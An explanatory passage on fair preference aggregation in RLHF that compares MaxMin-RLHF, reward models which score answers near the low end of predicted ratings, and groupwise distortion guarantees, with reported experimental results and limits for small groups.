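*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies something like Hibbard's lowest-rating rule to groups. The method sorts raters by their preferences, learns a separate reward model for each group, and trains the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive answers and a minority wanted short ones. A chatbot trained on a single reward became very positive and ignored length. The paper also proves that a single reward model must fit some groups badly, and that the guaranteed minimum error is larger for groups that are small or have unusual preferences.

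Their method is less likely than Hibbard's rule to break down because of one inconsolable person, since it averages that person's ratings with the rest of the group's. But averaging can also hide the bad treatment of one person in a contented group. A group that is very hard to please could still dominate the training.

Another approach penalises answers on which raters might disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, then judged the answer by a score near the bottom of that range. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving. One version of the new method cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This shows that the method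 can protect a concern that others would outweigh, though the raters in this test disagreed because they had different instructions, not because they came from different groups.

There may be no need to compromise when people can receive different answers. If half of all users like only answer A and half like only answer B, any single mixture gives them an average welfare of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, while giving each half its favourite raises the average to 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that does this for groups that may overlap, such as women and people over 60. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the group that did worst, the average distortion was 1.08, meaning that the best single mixture of coffees for that group would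 have been 8% better than what it got. With Nash learning, the distortion was 1.28, so the best mixture would have been 28% better.

Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. The college chatbot could likewise tell only poorer students about grants, if it knew who they were. Halpern and colleagues warn, though, that personalised answers may reinforce what people already believe. Everyone has to live with the same decision about the temple, the lift or the road, so personalisation can't replace a rule for weighing people's interests.

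Small groups are also harder to serve. For the same accuracy, Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee requires about ten times as many people in total when a group makes up 1% of users as when it makes up 10%. The developers have to list the groups before training starts, so a minority they don't think of gets no guarantee of its own.
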